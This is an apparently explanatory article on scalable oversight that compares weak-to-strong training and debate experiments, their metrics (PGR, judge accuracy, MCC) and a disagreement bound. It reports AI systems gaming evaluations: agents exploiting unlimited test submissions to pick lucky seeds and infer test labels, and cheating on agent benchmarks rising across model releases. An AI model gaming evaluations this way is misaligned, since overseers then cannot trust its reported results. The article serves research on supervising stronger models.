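# Why some oversight results improve as the supervised model grows stronger

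## What it means for oversight to improve with a stronger model

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives nearly the same definition. The problem arises because developers train language models partly on judgments of their output. A person or another model rates or labels the output, and training reinforces whatever earned a good rating. The overseer is the person or model that supplies these labels or verdicts. The supervised model receives them and is usually the more capable of the two. The capability gap is how far its capability exceeds the overseer's.

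One reason to expect oversight to get worse as this gap widens is that a more capable model should find more of its overseers' mistakes. A model trained on their approval can gain it through those mistakes as well as through correct work. This is judge exploitation, a form of reward hacking, and it requires no intent on the model's part.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, measured something like this in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. They trained agents on nine imperfect rewards across four simulated environments, then scored them on the outcome the designers wanted. In five of the nine cases, that outcome got worse as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five it dropped abruptly at some threshold. One reward used average traffic speed as a stand-in for short commutes.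 Small models learned to merge cars onto a highway, which slightly slowed everyone else. Larger models stopped the merging cars, so highway traffic stayed fast but the cars on the ramp couldn't get on.

The evidence from current language models is less uniform. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that exploitation worsens when the judging model is weaker than the model in training. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that cheating on agent benchmarks generally rose from one model release to the next. On the software benchmark SWEBench Pro, it rose from 24% of 49 tasks for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to 73% for its Fable 5, although such rates also depend on how many loopholes the tasks contain. By contrast, *SpecBench* (2026) found less reward hacking in stronger coding models, though none were free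 of it, using held-out tests that the agents could not optimise against. The stronger models probably did less of it because they were better at working out what the specification meant.

Two results look odd against that background. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) found that on language tasks, larger models trained on a weak model's labels recovered more of their own ability. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that a judge became more accurate as the debating models became more persuasive. Both results improve as the supervised model becomes more capable, but they measure different quantities.

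### Two kinds of experiment

Burns and colleagues use a small model in place of the human overseer. They finetune it on correct labels for some task, have it label new examples, and finetune a much larger model, the student, on those labels, errors included. Separately, they finetune the same large model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do, which is called the strong ceiling. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student outperforms the small model that taught it.

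The other family of experiments uses debate. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge reads the transcript and decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 on the idea that each debater has a reason to expose the other's false claims, so the judge does not have to find the flaws alone. Khan and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens (word fragments). The debaters can read the story and the judge cannot, although a tool confirms for the judge whether a quotation comes from the text. This design, called information asymmetry, uses access to the story as a stand-in for superior ability. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, logic and science where the judge sees everything the debaters see but is less skilled.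 A later variant replaces the two debaters with a proposer, which gives an answer, and a critic, which checks or attacks it.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for one answer. In the standard version, experimenters run consultancy once for the right answer and once for the wrong one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues concede that this probably makes it a weak baseline, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They also test open consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it would itself choose. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, so debate's lead over consultancy can grow as models get stronger even if accuracy under debate stays the same.

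Researchers strengthen a debater by swapping in a better model or by using best-of-N selection, which generates N candidate arguments and keeps the one that a preference model rates most likely to persuade the judge. They measure the debater's strength with an Elo rating, a skill score from chess, fitted to win rates. A debater with a 400-point lead is expected to win about 91% of matches. In self-play, copies of the same model argue both sides, so neither side has a stronger debater. Training studies also use "self-play" when one model learns both roles.

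### The recovered share

Burns and colleagues summarise each weak-to-strong run with the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong score} - \text{weak score}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak score}}$$

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Because that ceiling is in the denominator, the student's score and its PGR can move in opposite directions. A hypothetical case with one weak supervisor and two students illustrates this.

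| | Small student | Large student |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor's score | 60% | 60% |
| Student's score after training on weak labels | 66% | 72% |
| Strong ceiling | 70% | 85% |
| PGR | 6/10 = 0.60 | 12/25 = 0.48 |
| Points short of the ceiling | 4 | 13 |

The larger student scores six points higher, but its ceiling is fifteen points higher, so it leaves much more of its ability unused. It is the better choice for someone who wants a good classifier, but it gives more reason to worry that human supervision will fail to bring out what a superhuman model can do. Burns and colleagues found that PGR does fall in practice on chess puzzles as students grow under a given supervisor.

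A rising PGR would not fully resolve that concern either, because the shortfall in points equals (1 − PGR) multiplied by the distance from supervisor to ceiling. If the large student in the table had reached 77.5%, its PGR would be 0.70, higher than the small student's, but it would fall 7.5 points short of its ceiling, compared with 4 for the small student. It would need a PGR of 0.84 to match the 4-point shortfall.

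PGR is also sensitive to small errors when the gap is small. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which applies the measure to a related problem, warns that its values can become arbitrarily large when floor and ceiling nearly coincide. With two points between supervisor and ceiling, an error of one point in the student's score shifts PGR by 0.5. The smallest students in a scaling plot are the closest to their supervisor, so PGR is usually least reliable at the left end of the curve, and a trend that depends on those points deserves some suspicion.

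The floor also differs between papers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report that debate training recovered 45% of a performance gap. Their floor is the best accuracy the supervised model reached when it trained on a judge's verdicts without a critic (72.6%), and their ceiling is the accuracy it reached with an automatic answer checker (77.3%). Debate reached 74.7%, recovering 2.1 of the 4.7 points between them. That 45% measures how much debate adds to training without a critic, so it is not comparable to a PGR from Burns and colleagues, whose floor is the supervisor's own score.

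PGR also doesn't show whether weak labels were worth using. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore adds a second ratio: the error of a strong model trained on a limited set of correct labels, divided by the error of the weak-to-strong student. When this ratio is below 1, the few correct labels would have been the better choice, no matter how high the PGR is.

### The judge's verdicts

Debate experiments usually report judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the known correct answer. Khan and colleagues compute it from self-play matches, and for consultancy they average over two runs, one where the consultant defends the right answer and one where it defends the wrong one. Under both protocols, a judge that guessed at random would score 50% on average.

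That safeguard disappears when the supervised model proposes its own answer and the judge only accepts or rejects it. A stronger model is right more often, which raises the accuracy of even a judge that approves everything without checking. Such a judge is 60% accurate when the model's answers are correct 60% of the time, and 90% accurate when a stronger model's answers are correct 90% of the time. Judge accuracy can therefore rise with the model's capability even when oversight has not improved.

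*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses macro-F1 for this reason. The F1 score for a verdict combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict and what share of the cases that deserve the verdict receive it. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect", so the rarer class counts as much as the common one. The judge that approves everything has an F1 of zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 can never exceed 0.5. In the example above, though, it would still drift up from 0.38 to 0.47.

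Kenton, Janzer and colleagues prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which treats the judge as a classifier and correlates its verdicts with the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here *a* is the number of correct answers the judge accepted, *b* the number of incorrect answers it accepted, *c* the number of correct answers it rejected and *d* the number of incorrect answers it rejected. The coefficient is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. If a judge approves everything, the fraction is undefined and statisticians set it to 0 by convention, whether the model is right 60% or 90% of the time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues define reward hacking in their experiments as a fall in this coefficient during training.

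### Three claims, and what widens the gap

"Oversight improves with a stronger model" can mean that the supervised model's own score rises, that the recovered share of its ability rises, or that the judge's verdicts become more accurate. Weak-to-strong training and debate without training test different claims. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor writes its labels before the student sees them, so the labels are equally accurate for a large student and a small one, and any improvement must come from how the student uses them. In debate without training, the debaters don't learn, so only the verdicts can improve. An experiment that trains a model on a judge's verdicts can measure both the model's score and the verdicts' accuracy. In such an experiment, the score can keep rising while the verdicts become less accurate, because a judge that errs more often may still reward correct work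 more than incorrect work.

It also matters which party grew stronger. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models oversight as a contest between a guard and an opponent that tries to defeat it. Each has an Elo rating for the contest, which rises with its general capability, at its own slope, between a lower and an upper plateau. Suppose the two start with equal contest ratings, and each point of general capability adds 1 contest point for the guard and 0.5 for the opponent. If only the opponent gains 400 points of general capability, it pulls 200 contest points ahead, and the guard's chance of winning drops from 50% to 24%. If both gain 400 points, the guard leads by 200 contest points and has a 76% chance of winning. A graph of the second case would show oversight improving with "model capability", even though widening the capability gap by strengthening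 only the opponent makes oversight worse in this example.

Engels and colleagues found a positive slope for the judge in debate and a slope near zero for the debaters, and they describe this as oversight improving with intelligence. This improvement comes from the judge becoming more capable. Their model has no negative slopes, so a stronger opponent cannot improve the chances of a guard whose capability is fixed. For accuracy to rise under a fixed judge, as Khan and colleagues observed, some of the debaters' added capability has to help the judge.

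Researchers can also widen the gap by using a weaker overseer, and the results suggest that a wider gap does not help in itself. Burns and colleagues found that PGR generally rose with the size of the supervisor, and Khan and colleagues found that stronger judges were more accurate at every level of debater skill. If a rising curve under a fixed overseer is genuine, the benefit comes from the supervised model's ability and outweighs the harm from the gap. Comparisons between protocols can obscure this. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work step by step towards a consensus instead of arguing to a verdict. With the same models, this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge and lost to it by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger ones. The new protocol's advantage over debate was greatest where the gap was widest, which is useful for choosing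 a protocol but does not mean that weaker judges reached better verdicts.

| What the experimenters change | What rises | What the rise supports |
|---|---|---|
| A larger student under the same supervisor | The student's score | Very little alone, since the ceiling usually rises too |
| A larger student under the same supervisor | PGR | Weak labels waste a smaller share of a stronger model's ability |
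| Stronger debaters before the same judge, on the same questions | Accuracy with right and wrong answers in equal number, or MCC | A stronger supervised model makes the verdicts better |
| A stronger judge of the same debaters | Judge accuracy | Better overseers help; the gap has narrowed |
| Both parties | Judge accuracy | Nothing about the gap until someone varies each party separately |
| A weaker judge of the same debaters | One protocol's lead over another | That protocol suits weak judges |

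Only the second and third rows would count as evidence that a more capable supervised model can be easier to oversee. The strength of that evidence depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the experiment selects or trains for outputs the judge approves. Khan and colleagues chose the best of at most a few dozen candidate arguments from models that had never been trained against the judge. A model trained against a judge for many thousands of steps has far more opportunity to learn which errors the judge rewards.

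## Weak-to-strong training: where larger students recovered more and where they did not

Weak-to-strong training puts little optimisation pressure on the supervisor. The student learns from a fixed set of labels, so it cannot try out answers and discover which mistakes the supervisor would approve. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this kind of training on three kinds of task in 2023, and performance gap recovered (PGR) clearly rose with the student's size on only one.

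### How the experiment works

All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. They share an architecture and a pretraining dataset, and their pretraining compute spans seven orders of magnitude. The paper's "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from this family, not GPT-2 itself.

On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half. They trained the small model on the correct labels for the first half, then had it label the second half for the student. These labels were probabilities, such as a 70% chance that an answer is correct. The student trained on them for up to two passes through the data. Burns and colleagues decided when to stop by checking the student's agreement with the small model's labels on held-out examples, without using any correct labels.

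Repeating this for many pairs gives one curve per supervisor, which shows how PGR changes as the student grows while the source of the labels stays the same. Burns and colleagues mostly give PGR as a percentage, so 50% means 0.50.

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar subjects. Burns and colleagues turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions with the two answers about equally common, so guessing scores 50%. In the chess task, the model read the moves of a game and predicted the best next move. The supervisor and student each trained on 50,000 puzzles, and the supervisor labelled each puzzle with a single move instead of a probability. In the reward modelling task, the model predicted which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, using OpenAI's own data for ChatGPT. This task is the closest of the three to real oversight,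 because developers use reward models to train assistants. However, Burns and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train an assistant with it.

### Results by task

On the language tasks, much larger students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak supervisors. The share recovered rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and for the largest students it was often above 50%. This trend is for the median across datasets. Individual datasets varied, and on some of them larger models did worse even when trained on correct labels.

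Burns and colleagues give two figures for the widest gaps that are hard to reconcile. They write in the introduction that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap under a GPT-2-level supervisor, but in the results they report a median of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The lower figure is safer to quote for very weak supervision.

On chess puzzles, by contrast, PGR fell as the student grew for a given supervisor. It could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was close to zero under the smallest supervisors, where larger students scored about the same as smaller ones. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no chess finetuning. The pretraining data included games by fairly strong players, so the larger models could already solve many puzzles. In the cases where students got worse, training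 on weak labels suppressed this existing ability.

Reward modelling gave poor results nearly everywhere. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were close in size. Burns and colleagues added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points by first finetuning the student to predict the text of the chatbot replies, without using data on which ones people preferred. Stopping the training at the point of best test accuracy brought the total to about 30 to 40%, but finding that point in practice would require the correct labels.

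A smaller experiment on images also went against the main trend. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two DINO models, which had learned from images without labels, and Burns and colleagues trained only a simple classifier on top of each.

| ImageNet accuracy | DINO ResNet-50 | DINO ViT-B/8 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet supervisor | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Student trained on AlexNet's labels | 60.7% | 64.2% |
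| Strong ceiling | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| PGR | 57.8% | 41.5% |
| Points short of the ceiling | 3.0 | 10.7 |

The stronger student scored higher but recovered less of the performance gap. Two students are too few to establish a trend, but the experiment has one advantage over the language tasks. The DINO models were pretrained without classification labels, whereas a text model's pretraining data may well have included questions like those in the 22 datasets, along with their answers.

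The claim that larger students recover more depends on the language tasks. These include many datasets, which supports the claim, but all of them require a yes-or-no judgment. On the task that most resembles how developers supervise their models, students of every size recovered little from weak labels.

### The confidence loss

A student that trains only on weak labels is learning, in part, to reproduce the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues tried to counter this with an auxiliary confidence loss, a second training signal that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions:

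$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f(x), f_w(x)) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f(x), \hat f_t(x))$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability for one of the two answers and $f_w(x)$ is the weak label. $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's prediction rounded to 1 if it exceeds a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for assigning probabilities that differ from a target, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the student's own prediction gets.

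Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the student gives it 90%. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 30%, and so towards rejecting it. Now suppose the student's own prediction has a weight $\alpha$ of 0.75 in the target. If 90% is above the threshold, that prediction is rounded up to 1, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%, and the student keeps accepting the answer. $\alpha$ starts at zero and grows over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels dominate at the beginning.

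With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. This makes sense because the method helps only if the student's confident predictions are better than the supervisor's labels, and a student barely stronger than its supervisor has little to gain from training on its own predictions.

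The confidence loss therefore makes the size trend steeper, but size may not explain all of the extra slope, because Burns and colleagues set the maximum of $\alpha$ to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They chose the threshold so that half of each batch fell above it, which assumes that the two answers are equally common, and an overseer would not always know whether they are. In their favour, they tuned the method on smaller models and 8 of the datasets, and held back the full GPT-4 model and most of the other datasets.

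Scherlis and colleagues at EleutherAI tried the method in 2024 with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 as supervisor and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as student. It beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on a rank-based test). This is consistent with the 2023 result because, by their estimate, the pair falls in a range of sizes where Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect. The large improvement appeared at much wider gaps in size, which this pair could not test.

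### Training through intermediate models

Another way to handle a wide gap is bootstrapping, in which a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for a larger one still. Burns and colleagues tried this on chess with two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student. PGR improved, most for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size where direct training had levelled off. Each step used 50,000 new puzzles, so the full chain also used more data than direct training.

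In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues attribute this to how the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR) changes with the difference in size between supervisor and student. In chess, PGR was substantial when the student was slightly larger than its supervisor but almost zero when it was much larger, so several small steps worked better than one large one. On the other tasks, PGR stayed level or rose as the size difference grew, so there was less to gain from smaller steps.

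*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that intermediate models can even do harm when students are trained on mathematics problems. The study used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The teachers first learned through reinforcement learning to solve the problems. The student then wrote its own solutions, and the teacher scored each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write that token. Unlike the labels in the 2023 experiment, these scores depend on what the student currently writes.

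Every chain of intermediate models peaked below a student of the same size that had learned directly from the smallest teacher, even though the intermediate teachers were more accurate than the smallest one. In the curves that Bao and colleagues fitted, the smaller of two equally accurate teachers also transferred more. A teacher's accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how useful its supervision will be. The contrast with chess may also have a simpler cause. Direct teaching already worked well across the widest gaps here, so bootstrapping had less room to improve on it.

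### What newer models show

Later studies support the finding that students usually outperform their supervisors. They provide much less evidence on whether larger students recover a larger share of the performance gap, because most of them use students of about one size or change both the supervisor and the student at once.

EleutherAI's pair had a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where the team could measure it. On another four, all of the models were already close to perfect. *EnsemW2S* (2025) reports accuracies for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model supervising a 7-billion-parameter one. The PGRs calculated from those accuracies are 51% on science questions, 49% on questions about qualitative relationships and 28% on mathematics. These figures probably overstate how well the weak labels work, since the students also trained on the correct labels that the supervisor had learned from. The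 paper's method, which replaces the single supervisor with several models that vote, improved the student's accuracy on all three tasks.

The lowest default result on newer models again comes from human preferences. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of preferred chat replies, and their best result was a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 23%. That is a little above what Burns and colleagues found for reward modelling, although the data and models differ.

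Wen and colleagues then gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 97% in five days. The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, and some used this to select lucky random seeds or to work out individual test labels, so 97% is probably too high. The agents' best method carried over to mathematics and coding tasks. When the researchers tried another of the agents' strongest methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge, since they tried only one simple way of eliciting its preferences.

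| Study | Supervisor | Student | Task | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Qwen1.5, 0.5B | Llama 3, 8B | 21 language datasets | Above 0 on each |
| *EnsemW2S* | Qwen2.5, 3B | Qwen2.5, 7B | Science, relationships, mathematics | 51%, 49%, 28% (calculated) |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen1.5, 0.5B | Qwen3, 4B | Chat preferences | 23% tuned by people, 97% by AI agents |

This table is not good evidence of a size trend, because the tasks differ between rows and, in the last row, the method alone moved PGR by 74 points with both models held fixed. Some other published pairs are a poor test because the models are close in size. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) uses a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to supervise models of 7, 8 and 13 billion, and warns that PGR is invalid wherever the supervisor beats the student's ceiling. *Selective Weak-to-Strong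 Generalization* (2025) has wide gaps, using GPT-2 and a 1.8-billion-parameter model to supervise a 14-billion one, but it varies the supervisor and keeps the student the same.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which trains students on preference signals from a weaker model, claims that larger students gain more. It compares a 3-billion-parameter model teaching a 7-billion one with a 1.5-billion model teaching a 3-billion one. The first pair has both the larger student and the larger supervisor, so either could explain the result. The same paper found that a 7-billion student gained more from a 7-billion supervisor than from a 1.5-billion one.

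Student size may also be a proxy for how much the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 supervisor–student pairs on 15 tasks, with supervisors of 1–3 billion parameters and students of 7–9 billion. Students gained more on tasks where their predictions had differed more from the supervisor's. The students were too similar in size to test a size trend, but the result suggests that two equally large students could benefit very differently from the same labels. Goel and colleagues also argue that the usual ceiling is too low, because a student could in principle combine its own knowledge with what only the supervisor knows. If they are right, published PGR values overstate how much of the achievable improvement students make.

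In mathematics experiments, Bao and colleagues trained students of five sizes with teachers of the same five sizes. Whenever the student was larger than its teacher, its peak accuracy exceeded the teacher's. With the teacher held fixed, peak accuracy rose with student size, and their fitted curve implies that doubling the student's size removes about 19% of its remaining errors.

Bao and colleagues report this trend in accuracy rather than PGR, but PGR can be estimated for their two largest students. With the smallest teacher, which scored no more than about 41%, the 7-billion-parameter student peaked at 72.7% and the 14-billion one at 77.7%. With the best teacher for each, they reached 81.9% and 87.3%. If those best results serve as ceilings and the smallest teacher scored 40%, the students recovered 78% and 80% of the gap, falling 9.2 and 9.6 points short of their ceilings. With one run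 per pair, a two-point difference in PGR means little. On this evidence, the larger student was more accurate but recovered about the same share of the gap.

Even these recovered shares depend on stopping training at the right time. Bao and colleagues used test accuracy to identify each peak, and accuracy fell most clearly after the peak under the smallest teacher. The score the teacher gave kept rising during those declines, so an overseer who saw only that score would have had no reason to stop. They also found that starting by training the student to imitate the teacher's solutions did more harm the wider the gap between teacher and student.

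Two studies of distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, also cast doubt on measuring the trend at a single point. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) used smaller models as teachers during pretraining, with teacher and student each trained on 50 billion tokens. The larger students still improved on downstream tasks and on unfamiliar text. But on text like the training data, an 8-billion-parameter student became worse at predicting the next word under every smaller teacher, so the choice of test can reverse the conclusion.

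The amount of training matters too. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) varied the training data from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens and found that a student beat its weaker teacher only when the data was limited. With enough data, the student's error rose again until it matched the teacher's, because a larger model has the capacity to copy a smaller one exactly. Burns and colleagues likewise expected unlimited weak labels to drive PGR to zero in their own setup. Their language models made at most two passes over fairly small datasets, and much longer training could flatten the curve or reverse it.

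## Why a larger student may copy fewer of its supervisor's errors

On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that larger students reproduced fewer of their supervisor's errors. If finetuning on weak labels only taught a student to fit those labels, larger students should reproduce more of the errors, because they have more capacity to fit whatever labels they receive, including wrong ones. Burns and colleagues attribute the result to elicitation, meaning that the weak labels mainly indicate which task the student should perform, and the student performs it with ability it gained in pretraining.

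### The elicitation explanation

A model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. An overseer who labels programs by whether they follow the instructions would not need to teach the model that distinction. The labels would only need to be right often enough for training to pick it out. The model could then judge programs that the overseer cannot understand.

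A small model tends to fail on particular kinds of question, so a larger student can't simply average out its errors, as it could with enough examples if they were random. Two rules could account for the small model's labels, "answer correctly" and "answer as the small model would", and the second fits them perfectly. Burns and colleagues connect the second rule to an older worry in alignment theory, that a superhuman model trained on human judgments would learn to predict what a human would say instead of reporting what it knows.

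The elicitation explanation needs a reason why finetuning would teach the student the task rather than the supervisor's errors. The proposed reason is salience, meaning that pretraining has already given the large student a representation of the task but not of a small model's mistakes. A short finetuning run therefore changes the student less if it learns the task than if it learns to copy the mistakes. The explanation also assumes that the student does not withhold what it knows.

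### Agreement with the supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues tested for imitation by measuring how often the student gave the same answer as its supervisor on test questions. Under ordinary training, agreement was high for every task and model size, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. In those cases, the students must have copied some of the supervisor's errors, because a student that agreed only with correct answers could not agree more often than the supervisor was right.

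However, larger students agreed with the supervisor less, and the difference was clearest on questions the supervisor had got wrong. The trend appeared without early stopping and persisted when the researchers measured cross-entropy instead of accuracy. A hypothetical supervisor that is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions illustrates how this lower agreement affects the student's score.

| | Smaller student | Larger student |
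|---|---|---|
| Agrees where the supervisor is right | 90% | 90% |
| Agrees where the supervisor is wrong | 75% | 50% |
| Overall agreement | 84% | 74% |
| Student's accuracy | 64% | 74% |

On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, so lower agreement with the supervisor's errors raises accuracy. The agreement trend is therefore partly a restatement of the accuracy result. But it also shows that the improvement came from larger students copying fewer bad labels, rather than from following the good ones more closely.

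The table also helps us judge how much copying remained. On yes-or-no tasks, a student's overall agreement with its supervisor equals the student's accuracy when it copies exactly half of the supervisor's errors, and falls below that accuracy only when it copies fewer than half. Burns and colleagues report agreement below accuracy in only a handful of settings, where the confidence loss worked best, so most students apparently still copied at least half of their supervisor's errors on these tasks.

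A better test of the mechanism is to change the errors themselves. In initial experiments with artificial supervisors, Burns and colleagues found that students generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate. The explanation predicts this result, which does not follow from the arithmetic above.

### Evidence that the ability was already there

If a model needs the labels only to identify the task, a few examples should sometimes be enough. Burns and colleagues used seven of the language tasks to compare finetuning with few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the model's input and leaves its weights unchanged. Each prompt contained five correct examples. Prompting worked poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models it was competitive with finetuning on many tasks. Five examples can't teach much about ethics or commonsense reasoning, so these models must have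 had most of the ability already.

Prompting with examples labelled by the weak supervisor gave lower accuracy than prompting with correctly labelled ones. But for the largest students, prompting with weak labels matched or beat ordinary finetuning on weak labels. Finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better than either. These results help explain the size trend on language tasks, because the ability was easier to bring out in the larger models.

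A second experiment looked inside the student. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations while the model itself stays fixed. Burns and colleagues compared three ways of using correct labels on a subset of the language tasks:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the original model | 72% |
| Finetune on weak labels, then probe | 78% |
| Finetune the whole model on correct labels | 82% |

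Training on flawed labels made the correct answers easier for the probe to read from the student's activations, closing 60% of the performance gap between the first and last methods. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers. The student had evidently moved towards the intended task internally while still reproducing some of the supervisor's errors in its output. An overseer couldn't use this method directly, because the probe needs correct labels.

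Chess is a harder case for the explanation because weak labels suppressed ability that the larger models already had. Ability evidently has to be salient as well as present, but Burns and colleagues leave open how to define salience and why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks. Without an independent measure, "salient" may come to mean only "easy to elicit in practice". The best evidence against this objection is their reward modelling experiment, where they tried to raise salience in advance by training on the text of the replies, and recovery improved.

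### A bound based on disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also linked a student's improvement to its disagreement with its supervisor. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the student improves on the supervisor by at least the amount by which it fails to fit the supervisor's labels, which they call the misfit.

Their result applies to tasks where the answer is a number. The distance between two functions is their average squared difference over the inputs:

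$$d(f,g) = \mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)-g(x))^2\right]$$

Let $f^*$ be the true function, $f_w$ the weak supervisor's function and $f_s$ the function the student learns from the supervisor's labels. Let $V$ be the set of functions the student can learn. The theorem assumes that:

- training minimises squared error;
- $V$ is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in $V$ is also in $V$;
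- $V$ contains $f^*$, so the student could have represented the task perfectly;
- the student finds the function in $V$ that is closest to $f_w$ over all inputs, not just over a finite sample.

Convexity holds when finetuning adjusts only a final linear layer on top of fixed features. The supervisor's function can be anything. Under these assumptions:

$$d(f_s,f^*) \le d(f_w,f^*) - d(f_s,f_w)$$

If the supervisor's error is 0.25 and the student's disagreement with it is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15.

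The proof treats functions as points in space. The student's function is the projection of the supervisor's onto $V$, that is, the nearest point in $V$. Splitting $f^*-f_w$ into $(f^*-f_s)+(f_s-f_w)$ and squaring gives:

$$d(f_w,f^*) = d(f_s,f^*) + d(f_s,f_w) + 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[(f^*-f_s)(f_s-f_w)\right]$$

The theorem follows if the last term is not negative. To check this, move a fraction $t$ of the way from $f_s$ towards $f^*$. Convexity guarantees that the new function is still in $V$. Its distance from the supervisor is:

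$$d(f_s,f_w) + 2t\,\mathbb{E}\left[(f^*-f_s)(f_s-f_w)\right] + t^2\, d(f_s,f^*)$$

Since $f_s$ is the closest function in $V$ to $f_w$, this distance can't be smaller than $d(f_s,f_w)$. The last two terms must therefore add up to at least zero for every $t$ between 0 and 1. Dividing them by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero gives $2\,\mathbb{E}[(f^*-f_s)(f_s-f_w)] \ge 0$, the inequality needed for the proof.

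Suppose two equally common inputs both have a true value of 0, and the supervisor labels them 0.7 and 0.1. Its mean squared error is (0.49 + 0.01)/2, or 0.25. The student's features treat the two inputs as identical, so it must give both the same value, and the closest fit to the labels is 0.4. Its mean squared disagreement with the supervisor is 0.3², or 0.09, and its error is 0.4², or 0.16. The student copies the part of the error that the inputs share, but not the part that differs between them, because it can't represent that difference. A student that could distinguish the inputs would have copied both labels and ended with an error of 0.25.

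Extra capacity alone therefore does not help, because adding functions to $V$ lets the student fit the supervisor's errors more closely. The student benefits from features that represent the truth well and the supervisor's errors badly. Charikar and colleagues simulated a two-layer supervisor and an eight-layer student. With ample pretraining data, the student improved on its supervisor. When they cut the data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each, the student learned worse features than its supervisor and ended up less accurate.

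This reversal means that an overseer cannot estimate the student's improvement from disagreement alone, even though disagreement is easy to measure without correct labels. When the student had the poorer features, disagreement roughly matched the accuracy the student lost. A disagreement of 0.10 could therefore mean that the error fell by about 0.10 or rose by about 0.10, so an overseer would need some other reason to trust the student's features.

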